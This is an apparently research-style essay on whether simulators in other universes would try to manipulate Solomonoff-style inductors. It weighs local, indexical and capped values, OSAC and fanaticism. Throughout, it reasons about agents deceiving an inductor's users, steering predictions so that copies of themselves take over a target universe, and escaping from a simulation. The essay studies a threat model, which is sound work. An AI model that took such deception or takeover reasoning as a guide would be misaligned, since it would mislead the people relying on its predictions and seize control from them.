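In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, Matolcsi proposes Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care (OSAC) and rejects the idea that one formula should determine how much each universe matters. Under OSAC, the agent divides its concern among many distributions. Each distribution spreads weight over universes and moments within them, and can contribute only a limited amount of value. Matolcsi gives about 0.1% of the total to distributions based on mathematical simplicity and describes the number as "pretty made up".

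The remaining values start from distributions based on other human concepts. One of Matolcsi's examples ranks universes by how dramatic they are and gives half the weight to the most dramatic, a quarter to the next, and so on. Others give more weight to good worlds, to make the best even better, or to terrible ones, to make the worst a little less bad.

The argument for starting so broadly is that simplicity appeals to us only because we have seen how well simple laws work. Matolcsi imagines a voice from a burning bush announcing that the world is full of spirits and miracles and has only as much order as justice requires. It would be odd to ignore the voice because one had already decided to care only about mathematically simple worlds.

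The dramatic ranking, which Matolcsi offers only as an illustration, would make very few universes worth targeting. Weight halves with each place, so a universe 20 places below the simulators' own has slightly less than a millionth of its weight. In the invented case, only the 19 universes directly below home would qualify, along with any above it. Simplicity weights also halve at every step, but with the same break-even point they could admit about a million universes, because many universes can be equally complex while the ranking has only one in each place.

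Matolcsi also has two objections to simplicity weights that involve people exploiting the formula. In the first, a civilization builds a gold obelisk larger than any other in its universe. Its location is now easy to describe ("next to the biggest obelisk"), so everything that happens there gets more weight. Other civilizations respond with bigger obelisks, until all of them are wasting resources on a race that benefits hardly anyone. Matolcsi suspects that the real race would be over something duller, such as calculating distant digits of π.

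The second objection concerns people who live in a universe with simple laws and limited resources. They write a program for an ideal world that lasts forever and include copies of their own minds in it. The program is very long, so the ideal world has almost no weight, and they cannot run it because it never ends. Instead, they print the text and put copies of it all over the galaxies. The ideal world can then be described briefly as the result of finding the most common text in this simple universe and running it. This makes the ideal world important under the formula, even though the people have only distributed copies of its program.

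A penalty for long running times, as in the Speed Prior, does not seem to prevent either trick. Matolcsi thinks the penalty is too small to help because it grows only with the logarithm of the running time.

Both tricks affect whether simulators would intervene. Simulators who take the formula literally could use their resources to build an obelisk and make their own lives count for more, or they could write out worlds they like instead of trying to deceive strangers, which might fail. The value of these alternatives belongs in C, and it might be much greater than anything they could expect from manipulating an inductor.

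The second trick could also raise w. A target that takes 672 bits more than home to describe directly might have a much shorter description once the simulators have written its laws across their own universe, because the extra bits would only have to specify where to find that text. This could bring a complex target closer to the 19-bit limit, although specifying the text's location in fewer than 20 bits would still be difficult.

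Matolcsi expects any sensible set of values to include a "no shenanigans" clause, which would stop an agent from caring more about a universe because someone had advertised it. This seems to describe what most people value. But the clause has no precise definition, so nobody can calculate the weights of an agent that adopts it.

Matolcsi puts only 0.1% of care on simple universes, but they get nearly all of the influence on decisions. We seem to live in a world with simple laws, and it is hard to see how anything done here could help a world full of drama or miracles. It might if, say, a deity in the dramatic world had created ours. Matolcsi gives that kind of connection the same 0.1%, then divides by four because it is so contrived. Multiplying the remaining 99.9% of care by 0.1% and by a quarter gives about 0.025%, compared with 0.1% for simple universes directly, so that 99.9% receives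 about a fifth of the total influence. Matolcsi lowers this to 10% because it is unclear that our time is especially important to those universes, and then to 1% because nobody knows what would help them.

Simulators with the same values might reach a different result. Matolcsi's discount depends on there being no reliable way to affect a dramatic or miraculous world from a simple one, and the universal prior would provide one wherever someone in such a world used an inductor. The simulators could then act on some of the 99.9%. They would still have to compute that world's history to know what data the inductor had received, which is hard if the world has a very long program and impossible if it has none. People surrounded by miracles would also have less reason to trust a predictor built on the assumption that everything comes from a program. So these simulators would have a stronger motive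 than Matolcsi's figures imply, but perhaps few chances to act on it.

In a discussion below the essay, Matolcsi also uses the 0.1% to estimate how much beings in other kinds of universes would care about mathematically simple ones. That share covers all simple universes together, so any one target would get only part of it. A caring weight of the full 0.1% would be a thousand times the break-even weight in the invented case. Whether one target's part is enough to break even depends on how the beings divide the share and on how much of their concern goes to their own universe, since w compares their concern for the target with their concern for their own universe.

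Matolcsi worries that anyone using OSAC could adjust the weights until they got the answer they wanted. That flexibility is tolerable when someone is working out their own values, but it makes OSAC a poor guide to what an unknown civilization would do. OSAC does include a few general rules. It gives broad and natural distributions more weight than narrow ones, and Matolcsi is reluctant to give much weight to any distribution defined by what people happen to build.

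The category "universes where somebody uses an inductor" is too specific to matter much in itself under these rules. Simulators who followed these rules would ask whether a decision could change a noticeable fraction of some broader distribution, such as all universes with intelligent life. A decision that affects a single planet would change very little of that distribution. Simulators would do better to target inductors used in what Matolcsi calls a species' "crucial millennium", the period in which it either spreads to many planets or dies out.

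## Values tied to a place or to oneself

A farmer wants rain on her own fields, and parents want their own children to be safe. Such concerns may be as strong as any, but they are limited to a place or to the people someone cares about. Which of these limits applies affects whether simulators have a motive to manipulate inductors in other universes.

Local values concern only what happens in a particular region, such as one planet or the home universe. People can hold them about places where they don't live. Indexical values refer to the person who holds them, as when someone wants to survive or wants their own family or tradition to last. Two people who each want to survive have the same kind of value, but one may survive while the other dies.

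A value that refers to "this planet" can be local or indexical. Suppose some people who love the Earth learn that they have always lived on a perfect replica of it. They will hope that the original Earth does well if their values are local, and that the replica does well if their values are indexical. The difference has no practical effect as long as they are right about where they are.

David Lewis argued in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979) that some wants cannot be expressed as wants about how the world should be. He imagines two gods, one living on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest. Each knows every fact about their world but doesn't know which god he is. Both want the world to be exactly as it is. If one of them also wanted to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would want something more without wanting the world to be any different.

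Lewis concludes that whenever we want something, we want to have some property ourselves. He calls such attitudes de se, meaning "about oneself". Even an unselfish crusader who wants a world without avoidable misery wants the property of living in such a world, much as a snob wants to live in a better part of town. On this account, wanting "the world" to be good means wanting one's own world to be good, which implies no concern for any other world.

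### Why success is worth nothing to a local agent

Let h be the complete history of the home universe and t the complete history of the target. If an agent's values depend only on events at home, its utility function has the form

U(h, t) = u(h).

Suppose an attempt uses resources, which changes the home history from h₀ to h₁, and has a chance p of changing the target's history from t₀ to t₁. The expected change in utility is

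p × U(h₁, t₁) + (1 − p) × U(h₁, t₀) − U(h₀, t₀) = u(h₁) − u(h₀) = −C.

Both p and t have dropped out, so success has exactly zero terminal value, meaning value for its own sake, and no attempt is worthwhile, however few resources it uses. Even if an attempt uses only a single atom of the home universe, the agent loses that atom and gets nothing of terminal value in return.

If building the equipment is enjoyable or brings prestige, C can be negative, and local agents may build it for those reasons. For example, they might build an enormous beacon as a monument. But they would not care which prediction the beacon produced, so they would have no reason to work out an inductor's data and match it.

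In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu considers agents who want to make good predictions. Whether a prediction is good depends on what happens in the target, so these agents' utility depends on t even though they do the predicting in their own universe. Xu suggests that they might want to make our universe more predictable, and is unsure whether their influence would be malign.

The calculation assumes that nothing in the target affects what happens at home. An agent with seemingly local values could still have a motive to manipulate inductors there if events at home depended on the target or on a reward for helping, or if the agent's values turned out to cover some things in the target.

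### The philosophical case for caring only about one's own world

Lewis defended something close to giving other universes no weight at all, which may seem callous. He did so while answering an objection to modal realism, his theory that every possible world is as real as ours. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Adams asked what could be wrong with bringing about an evil if it would happen in some other world anyway. If you leave a child to drown, a counterpart of yours, someone in another world who closely resembles you, saves a child there. The total good and evil across all the worlds is the same whatever you do.

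Lewis (1986), in *On the Plurality of Worlds*, replied that wanting to live is "a want that I myself should have a certain property", not a want about the whole system of worlds. Wanting the whole system to be different makes no sense, he argued, because it could not have been different. Cresswell (2005), in *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can*, compared this with a lottery. People who buy tickets know that someone will win even if they don't, but they still want to win themselves.

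Lewis gave a similar answer about morality, writing that evils in other worlds are "neither here nor there" because they are not ours. Caring only about our own world need not be selfish. Nolan (2021) explains in *What Would Lewis Do?* that Lewis also counted concern for one's family, country or planet as "egocentric". He thought even an ethics covering everyone in our own world was too universal, and called it "a betrayal of our particular affections".

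sordavie (2004) objects in the forum post *Robert Adam's Indifference Objection to Lewis' Modal Realism* that this is inconsistent. Lewis analysed causes in terms of what happens in similar worlds, so sordavie argues that anyone who doesn't want to cause evil has to be concerned with their counterparts. But using other worlds to work out what an action would cause does not require wanting anything for the people in them. Simulators with local values could likewise study other universes in great detail and remain indifferent to them.

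Cresswell finds the egocentric reply convincing about self-interest but strange about morality, where many people reject the position that "we look after our own". He thinks modal realists don't need the reply, because when they say that your counterpart saves the child, they mean only that you could have saved the child, which is why you are to blame if you don't.

This doesn't help simulators who want to ignore a target universe, because the people there are real, not just possible, on the argument's assumptions. Their situation is closer to one of Mark Heller's cases, which Cresswell discusses. One child is drowning on Earth and another on a distant planet. Only one person could rescue each child, and linked particles in the two rescuers' brains ensure that exactly one of them will decide to help. Heller thinks the rescuer on Earth may then have no clear duty to act. Cresswell accepts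 that a second real child could make such a difference, but denies that other possible worlds are real in that way.

Lewis's point about futility does not help them either. In his system every possible outcome happens somewhere and no choice can change the total, whereas the simulators may be able to affect how a particular decision turns out. Even if every computable universe exists and some other universe has the opposite outcome, an agent that cares about some universes more than others still has a reason to want things to go well in the ones it cares about most.

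Loyalty is a good reason to put some people first but a weaker reason to give everyone else no weight. Nolan suspects that Lewis rejected only moral systems concerned entirely with everybody's welfare, not all concern for strangers. Lewis also called consequentialism "right as a limiting case", which Nolan takes to mean that saving thousands or millions of innocent lives can matter more than duty and honour.

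Someone who would save a friend over a hundred thousand strangers, but not over half a million, gives each stranger at least one 500,000th of her friend's weight. That is twice the break-even weight in the invented case, so despite her extreme loyalty she would have a reason to intervene, provided that strangers in other universes count as much to her as strangers in her own. A weight of exactly zero would mean she was completely indifferent to people in other universes, and loyalty to her friends does not require that.

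### Suspecting that one lives inside an inductor

The descendants in Christiano's story care a great deal about their own world. But its physics looks to them like something a computer scientist would define, so they take seriously the idea that they exist inside somebody's inductor. They put a tiny fraction of their resources into escaping, which is still enough for a billion billion years of research.

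Christiano also suggests that the civilization could limit what it gives up by leaving the decision to chance. If it tries to escape with a probability of only 1%, it loses log₂ 100, or about 7 bits, of its weight in the prior. Cohen objects that when something makes up 1% of what reasonable agents value, they don't take a 1% chance of devoting themselves entirely to it. Christiano replies that a random choice is only one option, and that the civilization would choose another if that gave it more influence for the same sacrifice. This exchange is about how the civilization would act on its motive, not what the motive is.

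In the story, the descendants suspect that the inductor's users live in a more important universe, which gives them a reason to intervene even if they gain nothing. But the word "escape" suggests that their own future is at stake, which could also motivate people who care about nobody outside their home universe.

Such people would have the same problem as Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library. Lewis borrows the example from the philosopher John Perry. Lingens can read his own biography and a detailed description of the library without learning who or where he is. Similarly, the descendants know their physics completely but cannot tell whether they are in a Turing machine or in some other structure that behaves the same way. Lewis adds that Lingens wants to get out himself and would not be content to know that someone just like him does.

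An agent that cares only about its home universe has much less reason to try to escape. The program that defines that universe determines everything that happens there, so the inductor's users can run it or stop it but cannot change what it computes. Editing it would produce a different program with a different history. The agent therefore has nothing to gain from outside if it thinks its universe is real whether or not anyone runs the program.

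If the simulators think their universe exists only while someone is running it, even their local values give them a reason to keep the inductor on. That usually means predicting accurately, since a practical inductor would probably stop running a program after rejecting it. The simulators could destroy the universe they wanted to protect by deceiving the users. Deception would make sense only if it secured something better, for instance a promise to run their universe permanently on another machine.

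For agents with indexical values, the condition for an attempt to be worthwhile is

q × p × G > C,

where q is their credence that their future depends on an inductor's users, p is the chance of success if it does, and G is the value to them of escaping. With p = 10^(−6) and C = 10^(−12), as in the invented case, q × G has to be greater than 10^(−6). If escaping would be worth as much to them as their entire home universe, they need only slightly more than a one-in-a-million suspicion. For them, this credence does the work that a caring weight does for agents who care about others.

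A high credence is not enough, though. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi assigns a decent chance to being in a short simulation that will soon end, perhaps with a message of thanks in the sky. Matolcsi would still refuse a $100 bet that the message will appear, because money would be worthless if it did. The descendants also have to ask what they could gain if they were right. At best, somebody in the target universe would start a new computation containing people just like them, so G depends on whether the descendants would regard those people as themselves.

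### When a copy counts as oneself

In Xu's example, people in a target universe ask an inductor "what program should be written and executed next?", and simulators in another universe steer its answer to "write themselves into existence" there. The original simulators remain in their own universe, so whether they gain anything depends on what they wanted.

Lewis notes that he might expect his cat, Bruce, or expect a cat but no particular one. He also says that "I want a cat" usually means that I want a cat's company, though it could mean that I want to own one. A target universe full of cats would satisfy none of these wants, because he would never meet any of the cats. It would satisfy only someone who wanted there to be more cats, wherever they were. Similarly, copies would satisfy simulators who want there to be people like them, but may do nothing for simulators who want to live on themselves.

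Matolcsi doubts that we can consistently care about "this me" and no other copy. Matolcsi imagines a civilization that is simulating the Earth and makes many versions of a person who has begun to think about simulations. It runs them for an hour, then deletes all but one and returns the last one to the main simulation. A person in this position would probably soon disappear. But Matolcsi would not mind, since the surviving version would also be "basically 'me'", and losing the last hour would be no worse than forgetting a drunken party.

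This shows that one can be relaxed about losing a copy, but not that it would be inconsistent to mind. On Lewis's account, one can coherently want to have the property of being the one who survives. This want is hard to act on, because copies with the same memories and evidence will make the same choice, and none of them can help itself in particular. Before they diverge, someone who cares only about "this me" will therefore often act like someone who cares about all of them. Once they have diverged, the original can recognize her home and ignore the copy elsewhere. So simulators could hold such values, though they could not always tell which copy they were protecting.

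Matolcsi thinks another kind of selfishness is coherent, in which a person values everyone's experiences but gives more weight to those of beings more similar to herself. She might care more about humans than about other animals, more about friends than about strangers, and most about future versions or copies of herself. Matolcsi compares this to an extreme form of nationalism, and has some values of this kind but thinks it is bad to discount dissimilar beings too heavily.

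Care of this kind can extend to other universes, but it gives simulators very different reasons to act depending on who would benefit. Suppose they give strangers in the target universe a weight of 10^(−9) and their own copies a weight of one half. In the invented case, changing a decision so that strangers prosper would have an expected value of 10^(−15), less than the 10^(−12) the simulators would give up to make the change. Changing it so that the target's resources go to running copies would have an expected value of 5 × 10^(−7), which is 500,000 times what they would give up. These simulators would therefore not act just to help the inhabitants, but would try to replace them with copies if they could.

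Simulators who want copies of themselves could make them at home, without deceiving anyone. Matolcsi suggests that selfish people might end up using part of their wealth to run happy simulations of their earlier selves. But one attempt to manipulate an inductor takes a trillionth of the home universe's resources and has a one-in-a-million chance of gaining a whole universe of copies. Spending the same resources at home would fill only a trillionth of the universe with copies. Simulators who want as many copies as possible should therefore prefer the attempt. If they only want some copy to survive, backups at home are enough unless the home universe is going to end.

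A commenter on the essay argues that some copies are more central to our identity than others because of what they can do in the world around them, and that calling this "similarity" would be misleading. This could strengthen the motive, since a copy that had just taken control of a target universe could do a great deal.

Concern for relatives or traditions can also extend to other universes if a duplicate would be good enough. People who want their religion practised as widely as possible could be pleased if strangers in another universe adopted it, but parents who want their daughter to be happy would not usually be comforted by a happy duplicate of her there.

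### Working for somebody else

Local agents could also help with an intervention in return for something they want at home. They could most easily trade with neighbours who do care about other universes. In the invented case, such a neighbour expects a gain of 10^(−6) from an attempt that takes 10^(−12) of the home universe's resources. She could pay the people who do the work 10^(−9), a thousand times the resources they use, and still keep 99.9% of the expected gain. Local values would then not prevent the intervention, but somebody in the home universe would still need other values and enough wealth to pay.

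The benefit could also come from another universe. Xu suggests that civilizations with different preferences might use acausal trade to form groups that push predictions in an agreed direction. The philosopher Leslie (1991) illustrates how action without contact might work. If you have an exact double in a separate half of the universe, your double throws a stone whenever you do, so you can ensure that a bird dies there by throwing a stone here. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing". A civilization might similarly help others because its choice to help ensures that civilizations that reason the same way will help it.

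Other civilizations could benefit a civilization that cares only about its own universe by leaving its inductors alone, so that it can trust their predictions. But it could also protect itself by not using inductors for important decisions. Xu notes that if every civilization did this, none would have a reason to influence the prior. Because a civilization has this alternative, it should give up no more for protection than the advantage of a trustworthy inductor over its other ways of making predictions. For a civilization that already controls most of its universe, that advantage may be small, though it could still exceed a trillionth of its resources.

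Outsiders could also simulate the home universe and reward the people in the simulation for helping, perhaps by sending rain to their fields. Matolcsi regards offers of real value from simulators as a fair deal, not a trick. Sending the rain would make the simulation's history diverge from that of the original universe. Agents with indexical values might still accept the offer because they could be the ones in the simulation. Agents who care about the original universe itself would refuse, because simulated rain does nothing for the original fields.

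Some values would still give their holders no motive of their own to manipulate inductors. Suppose a woman wants one particular forest to survive and would not accept a duplicate. If she believes that the forest exists whether or not anyone runs a program containing it, nothing that happens in a target universe can help her. The same is true if she wants her own daughter to be happy and is certain that neither of them is inside an inductor. She might still work on an intervention if a neighbour paid her. But in a civilization made up entirely of people like her, no neighbour would want to pay, and the only possible payment would be something that the inhabitants of another universe could provide in the civilization's own universe.

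## Values that can be satisfied

Values are satiable if further resources serve them less and less, or not at all past some point. A hungry person wants dinner, for example, but has no use for ten more the same evening. Agents with satiable values might be expected to leave inductors alone, because a civilization that controls its home universe already has nearly everything resources can give it and has little to gain from a second universe.

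But a satisfied agent that cares little about gaining a universe will also care little about losing a trillionth of its own. Whether the attempt is worthwhile depends on whether the universe or the trillionth loses its value faster, and that depends on what the cap applies to.

### Four kinds of cap

Keep the numbers of the invented case, but let the value of resources R be

u(R) = 1 − e^(−R/k),

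where k sets how quickly the agent becomes satisfied. Resources of k give it 63% of the most it could ever have, 3k give it 95%, and no amount gives it more than 1. Let the home universe contain 20k. The agent is then short of the maximum by only e^(−20), or about 2 × 10^(−9). An attempt uses a trillionth of the home universe, or 2 × 10^(−11) k, for a one-in-a-million chance of another 20k.

Suppose that the cap applies to the total over all universes. Success raises the agent's value from u(20k) to u(40k), a gain of

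e^(−20) − e^(−40) ≈ 2 × 10^(−9).

Multiplying by the chance of success gives an expected gain of about 2 × 10^(−15). At 20k, value grows at a rate of e^(−20)/k, so the resources spent are worth

C ≈ 2 × 10^(−11) k × e^(−20)/k ≈ 4 × 10^(−20).

The expected gain is 50,000 times the loss. For the agent whose value is linear in resources, the ratio was a million, so becoming satisfied reduces the advantage by a factor of only 20. The tiny number e^(−20) appears in both the gain and the loss, so it cancels out.

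This result does not depend on how many resources the agent has, as long as the attempt uses a fixed amount. If the attempt always uses a trillionth of the home universe, the advantage shrinks as that universe gets bigger, but disappears only when the home universe contains about a million k. The formula also makes utility approach its cap rather quickly. With u(R) = R/(R + k), which does so more slowly, the expected gain is about 500,000 times the utility lost by making the attempt.

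Suppose instead that the agent applies the cap to each universe separately and adds up the results, and that the target would otherwise contain nothing it values. The resources spent at home are still worth only 4 × 10^(−20), but success adds u(20k), which is almost 1. The expected gain is 10^(−6), or about 2 × 10^13 times the value of the resources spent. This agent has far more reason to intervene than the linear one. It gains little from adding resources to a universe that already has plenty, but there may be no limit to the number of universes that lack what it values.

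Such agents would look for targets that would otherwise be empty. If a target's inhabitants were already going to use 3k as the simulators wish, success could add only 5% of the maximum. The simulators could also leave 17k of a target's 20k to its inhabitants and still get 95% of what they wanted.

An agent with local values cares only about resources in its own universe, so its expected gain from manipulating inductors in other universes is zero, whether or not its values are capped. The natural expectation is correct only in this case.

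Finally, an agent might have a hard cap that it has already exceeded, such as wanting k when it has 20k. If the cap covers all universes together, the agent neither gains nor loses anything by trying, so even a mild secondary preference, such as curiosity or laziness, would decide whether it tries. If the cap applies to each universe separately, the agent loses nothing by trying and success in an empty target universe is worth the full amount, so any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile.

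| What the agent's value depends on | Expected gain | Value of resources spent | Gain divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All resources, without a cap | 10^(−6) | 10^(−12) | 1,000,000 |
| All universes together, with a gradual cap | 2 × 10^(−15) | 4 × 10^(−20) | 50,000 |
| Each universe separately, with a gradual cap | 10^(−6) | 4 × 10^(−20) | 2 × 10^13 |
| Home only, with a gradual cap | 0 | 4 × 10^(−20) | 0 |
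| All universes together, with a hard cap already reached | 0 | 0 | undefined |

### Whether one universe could fill the cap

The figure of 20k assumes that one universe is enough to bring the agent close to its cap. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* series, discusses a similar assumption about humanity's future. It calls a moral view "easygoing" if a wide range of futures come close to the best achievable one, and "fussy" if very few do. Satisfied simulators would be easygoing about their own universe.

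Linear views are hard to satisfy. About 20 billion galaxies are within humanity's reach, so on a linear view an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most views with a cap are also hard to satisfy. If the cap applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity can't change the total by much, because the universe is so large. A short stretch of a curve is nearly straight, so such a view is approximately linear over the range that humanity can affect.

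The same applies to simulators who cap the total over all universes. If k were as large as a thousand home universes, the expected gain from an attempt would be almost exactly a million times the value given up to make it, as in the linear case. The cap matters only if it is low compared with what one universe can hold.

A low cap is easier to make sense of if it applies to the difference the agent itself makes, whatever happens elsewhere. Simulators with this kind of value would add what they achieved in the target to what they had achieved at home, so the result is again 50,000. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider such views implausible, partly because the views can favour an option over an alternative that gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some.

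Good and bad things may also have separate caps. Suppose that a happy society around one star gets at least halfway to the cap on good things, and that an equal amount of suffering gets equally far towards the cap on bad things. If a civilization fills 10^22 stars and devotes one part in 10^22 to suffering, it contains a star system's worth of suffering. That is enough to cancel half of the greatest possible value, even if everything else goes well.

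The badness of suffering may have no cap. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, doubt that additional years of bad life become less bad as they accumulate. Simulators could therefore have all the happiness they want and still care fully about suffering in other universes. If the suffering in a target is a trillionth as bad as a full home universe is good, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing it is worth 10^(−18) of that universe's value. That is about 24 times the value of the resources used, assuming no suffering is left at home to use them on.

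OSAC, the proposal for dividing one's concern among many distributions of worlds, also has caps, but equal improvements add equal value until the cap is reached. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, Matolcsi gives the example of a distribution that covers all of space and time and has 2% of the total weight. Filling it with joy would earn the full 2%, and no more than that even if space turned out to contain a hundred times as many stars. Below that limit, increasing the joyful fraction from 0.002 to 0.003 adds 0.001 × 2%, and the next thousandth adds just as much.

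Agents with such values therefore want to expand. Matolcsi contrasts OSAC with the views of some average utilitarians, who would be content with a garden on Earth for a few million very happy people. Such a garden would be a negligible part of any broad distribution, while civilizations with worse values spread through the stars in other branches of the quantum multiverse. For simulators who follow OSAC, their home universe is a similarly small part of the whole. A target with the same resources and weight would add as much value as their home universe, so they would have about the same reason to intervene as the linear agent.

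Matolcsi would nonetheless choose a guaranteed future confined to Earth over a one-in-a-million chance of humanity conquering the universe, because some of the distributions give extra weight to Earth. The simulators in the invented case don't have to make that choice, since they risk only a trillionth of their universe.

### Costs that do not shrink with wealth

The discussion so far has covered only the resources an agent would use for manipulation, which lose their value as it becomes satisfied. Effort, danger and offence to its other values may matter just as much to a satisfied agent, and they are the best reason to expect that it would not bother.

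An agent with a gradual cap on all universes together can accept very little risk to its home universe. Its expected gain from the attempt is only 2 × 10^(−15), while everything it has at home is worth almost 1, so the attempt is not worthwhile if it has more than a one-in-500-trillion chance of ruining the home universe. The linear agent could accept a risk of almost one in a million, and so could the agent that caps each universe separately.

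A dislike of deceiving strangers works in the same way. If it counts against the attempt as much as losing 10^(−14) of everything the agent values, it outweighs the expected gain by a factor of about five. A richer agent would be deterred by an even weaker dislike. If home contained 30k instead of 20k, the expected gain would be only about 10^(−19). Rich civilizations with a low cap on the total are therefore easy to deter, provided that something other than resources counts against the attempt.

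Whether this deterrent works can also depend on facts unrelated to the attempt. Suppose the agent's dislike of deception counts for 10^(−16), which is too little to stop it. The agent then discovers a distant universe, beyond anyone's influence, whose inhabitants already enjoy 10k of what it values. This brings the total closer to the cap and reduces the expected gain by a factor of about 22,000, to roughly 10^(−19). The dislike of deception now outweighs the expected gain, although neither the target nor the people the agent would deceive have changed.

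Beckstead and Thomas regard this kind of dependence as a serious problem for caps. They argue that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people would hardly be trivial just because wonderful things had happened in remote galaxies long ago. Wilkinson uses ancient Egypt to make the same point and defends the argument against recent critics in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. Simulators might hold capped values despite their strangeness, but a civilization that found this objection convincing would have a reason to give up a cap on the total.

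A satisfied agent may also worry about losing what it has. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians cannot quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the past was good, the world's value is already near the cap, and further benefits add almost nothing. An agent with capped values might therefore choose a policy that helps a few people only if the past was terrible over one that helps everybody only if the past was good.

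Simulators could treat a second universe as insurance for similar reasons. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a disaster will destroy everything they value at home. If it does, success in the target is worth almost 1 to them, even with a cap on the total. The expected gain rises to about

10^(−3) × 10^(−6) = 10^(−9),

roughly 500,000 times what it was without the disaster. Scruples that would have stopped them before may no longer be enough. They would still do better to spend the resources on safety at home if that reduced the chance of disaster by more than a millionth of its present size.

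### Refusing to act on tiny probabilities

Simulators might also refuse because the attempt will almost certainly fail. *In defence of fanaticism*, by Wilkinson, compares a charity that will certainly save a life by distributing bednets with one that funds research with a minuscule chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. Most people would choose the bednets, but anyone who multiplies value by probability and puts no cap on value has to choose the research, however small its chance. Wilkinson defines fanaticism as the claim that for any guaranteed finite value and any probability above zero, there is some finite prize large enough that having that probability of winning it is better than the guaranteed value.

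People act on chances smaller than one in a million when they put on seat belts to guard against a fatal crash on a short drive. But if the simulators' real chance of success were 10^(−30), their attitude to tiny probabilities could determine whether they considered manipulation worthwhile.

The simplest way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore every outcome whose probability is below some threshold, say one in 100,000. Beckstead and Thomas point out that what gets ignored then depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. Ten happy years could turn out in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, and it would be absurd for the rule to ignore them all. They suggest a better version, which ignores only unusually good and unusually bad outcomes, except to break ties.

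Simulators who followed such a rule would reject a single attempt in the invented case but might accept a large programme of attempts. If attempts succeed or fail independently, a million of them use a millionth of the home universe and have a 63% chance of at least one success, which the rule would no longer exclude. But the one-in-a-million figure may mainly reflect doubt about whether the scheme can work at all, for instance because inductors may give the simulators' universe too little weight. In that case, all the attempts would probably fail together, and repeating them wouldn't help.

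Ignoring small probabilities can also make an agent's plans inconsistent. Suppose that simulators have a one-in-ten chance of finding a suitable target and, if they find one, a one-in-50,000 chance of success. Once they found a target, they would want to intervene, because one in 50,000 is above their threshold. Before then, their overall chance is one in 500,000, which is below the threshold, so they would refuse to make even the smallest preparations. In *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022), Christiano calls such reversals "pretty bizarre" and considers ignoring small probabilities much less appealing than giving up unbounded value.

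Beckstead and Thomas show how hard it is to find a comfortable position on tiny chances of enormous prizes. In their story, a dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket with a 0.999 probability of ten years, then for one with a 0.999² probability of a hundred years, and so on. Each exchange multiplies the prize by ten and reduces the chance of getting it by only 0.1%. After 50,000 exchanges, the man's chance is less than one in 10^21, and he dies that night.

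Anyone who evaluates such gambles has to be reckless, be timid, or reject transitivity. A reckless agent will give up any certain good for a chance, however tiny, of something vast enough. A timid agent will sometimes refuse an enormous increase in the prize to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Rejecting transitivity means saying that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

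Our dislike of recklessness may partly reflect how badly we handle small probabilities. Wilkinson cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false-positive rate was one in 100 as when it was one in a million. In another study, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. A civilization able to simulate other universes might not share these weaknesses. Its members might still reject gambles with a low probability of success, but human intuition is poor evidence that they would.

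Capping value is the most natural way to be timid, and Christiano gives an argument for doing so. Imagine a series of outcomes X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on, each so much better than the last that a half chance of it, with X₀ otherwise, is better than having the previous outcome for certain. Now consider the lottery

L = ½X₀ + ¼X₁ + ⅛X₂ + …,

where the fractions are the chances of each outcome. Replace every prize with the gamble that is better than it. X₀ becomes an even chance of X₀ or X₁, X₁ becomes an even chance of X₀ or X₂, and so on. Since every prize has improved, the new lottery should be better than L. But its chance of X₀ is half of ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, which is ½. Its chance of X₁ is half of ½, which is ¼, and the later chances match as well. The new lottery is L itself, so L would have to be better than L.

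A commenter on Christiano's post argues that if an agent uses the universal prior and its value is computable but has no upper limit, the sums in its expected values fail to converge. A short program can pick a level of value at random and then search through possible outcomes until it finds one at least that good, and the universal prior gives this program a reasonable weight. Simulators who used the universal prior for their own beliefs would therefore have a strong reason to cap their values or change how they reason about uncertainty.

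Such a cap would protect them from the most extreme gambles. With a gradual cap on all universes together, an attempt that uses 2 × 10^(−11) k is worthwhile only if its chance of success is at least 2 × 10^(−11), however large the target is. An agent with linear values has no such minimum, because a big enough target can make any chance above zero worth taking. In the invented case, the chance is one in a million, which is 50,000 times the capped agent's minimum, so that agent should still intervene.

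### Uncertainty about whether to have a cap

The simulators might not be sure whether their values should have a cap. Suppose they are 99% confident in a gradual cap on all universes together and 1% confident in linear values, and that everything at home is worth about 1 on both views. Averaging the two views gives an expected gain of about 10^(−8) from using resources worth about 10^(−14), and nearly all of both figures comes from the linear view. The gain is a million times the value of the resources, the same ratio as if the simulators were certain that value is linear.

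Beckstead and Thomas argue more generally that an agent who maximizes expected value under moral uncertainty must be reckless if it has any confidence in a reckless view. Which view dominates a choice also depends on how the agent compares the views' scales, and Moorhouse and MacAskill show that changing the method of comparison can reverse the recommendation. On the methods they find most plausible, the gap between extinction and the best achievable future matters more on the uncapped view. Simulators who compared the views this way would have an even stronger reason to intervene than the 1% implies.

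## How small a share of a civilization would have to care

Few civilizations would have a single set of values. Some members might care only about their own planet, a few might want happiness in every universe, and many might rarely think about other universes. Christiano's argument requires some civilization in a simple universe to try to control predictions, but it doesn't require most of its members to want this. The share who must want it depends on how the universal prior treats unlikely behaviour and how the members settle their disagreements.

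### The price of unlikely behaviour

Christiano thinks it is very hard to predict exactly what a civilization will do, but much easier to say that a certain action is not too unlikely. If a civilization has a plausible motive for a strategy, we should assign a reasonable chance to its carrying the strategy out. A one-in-a-thousand chance reduces the strategy's weight in the universal prior a thousandfold, which is equivalent to making a program about 10 bits longer. For a one-in-a-hundred chance, the equivalent is about 7 bits.

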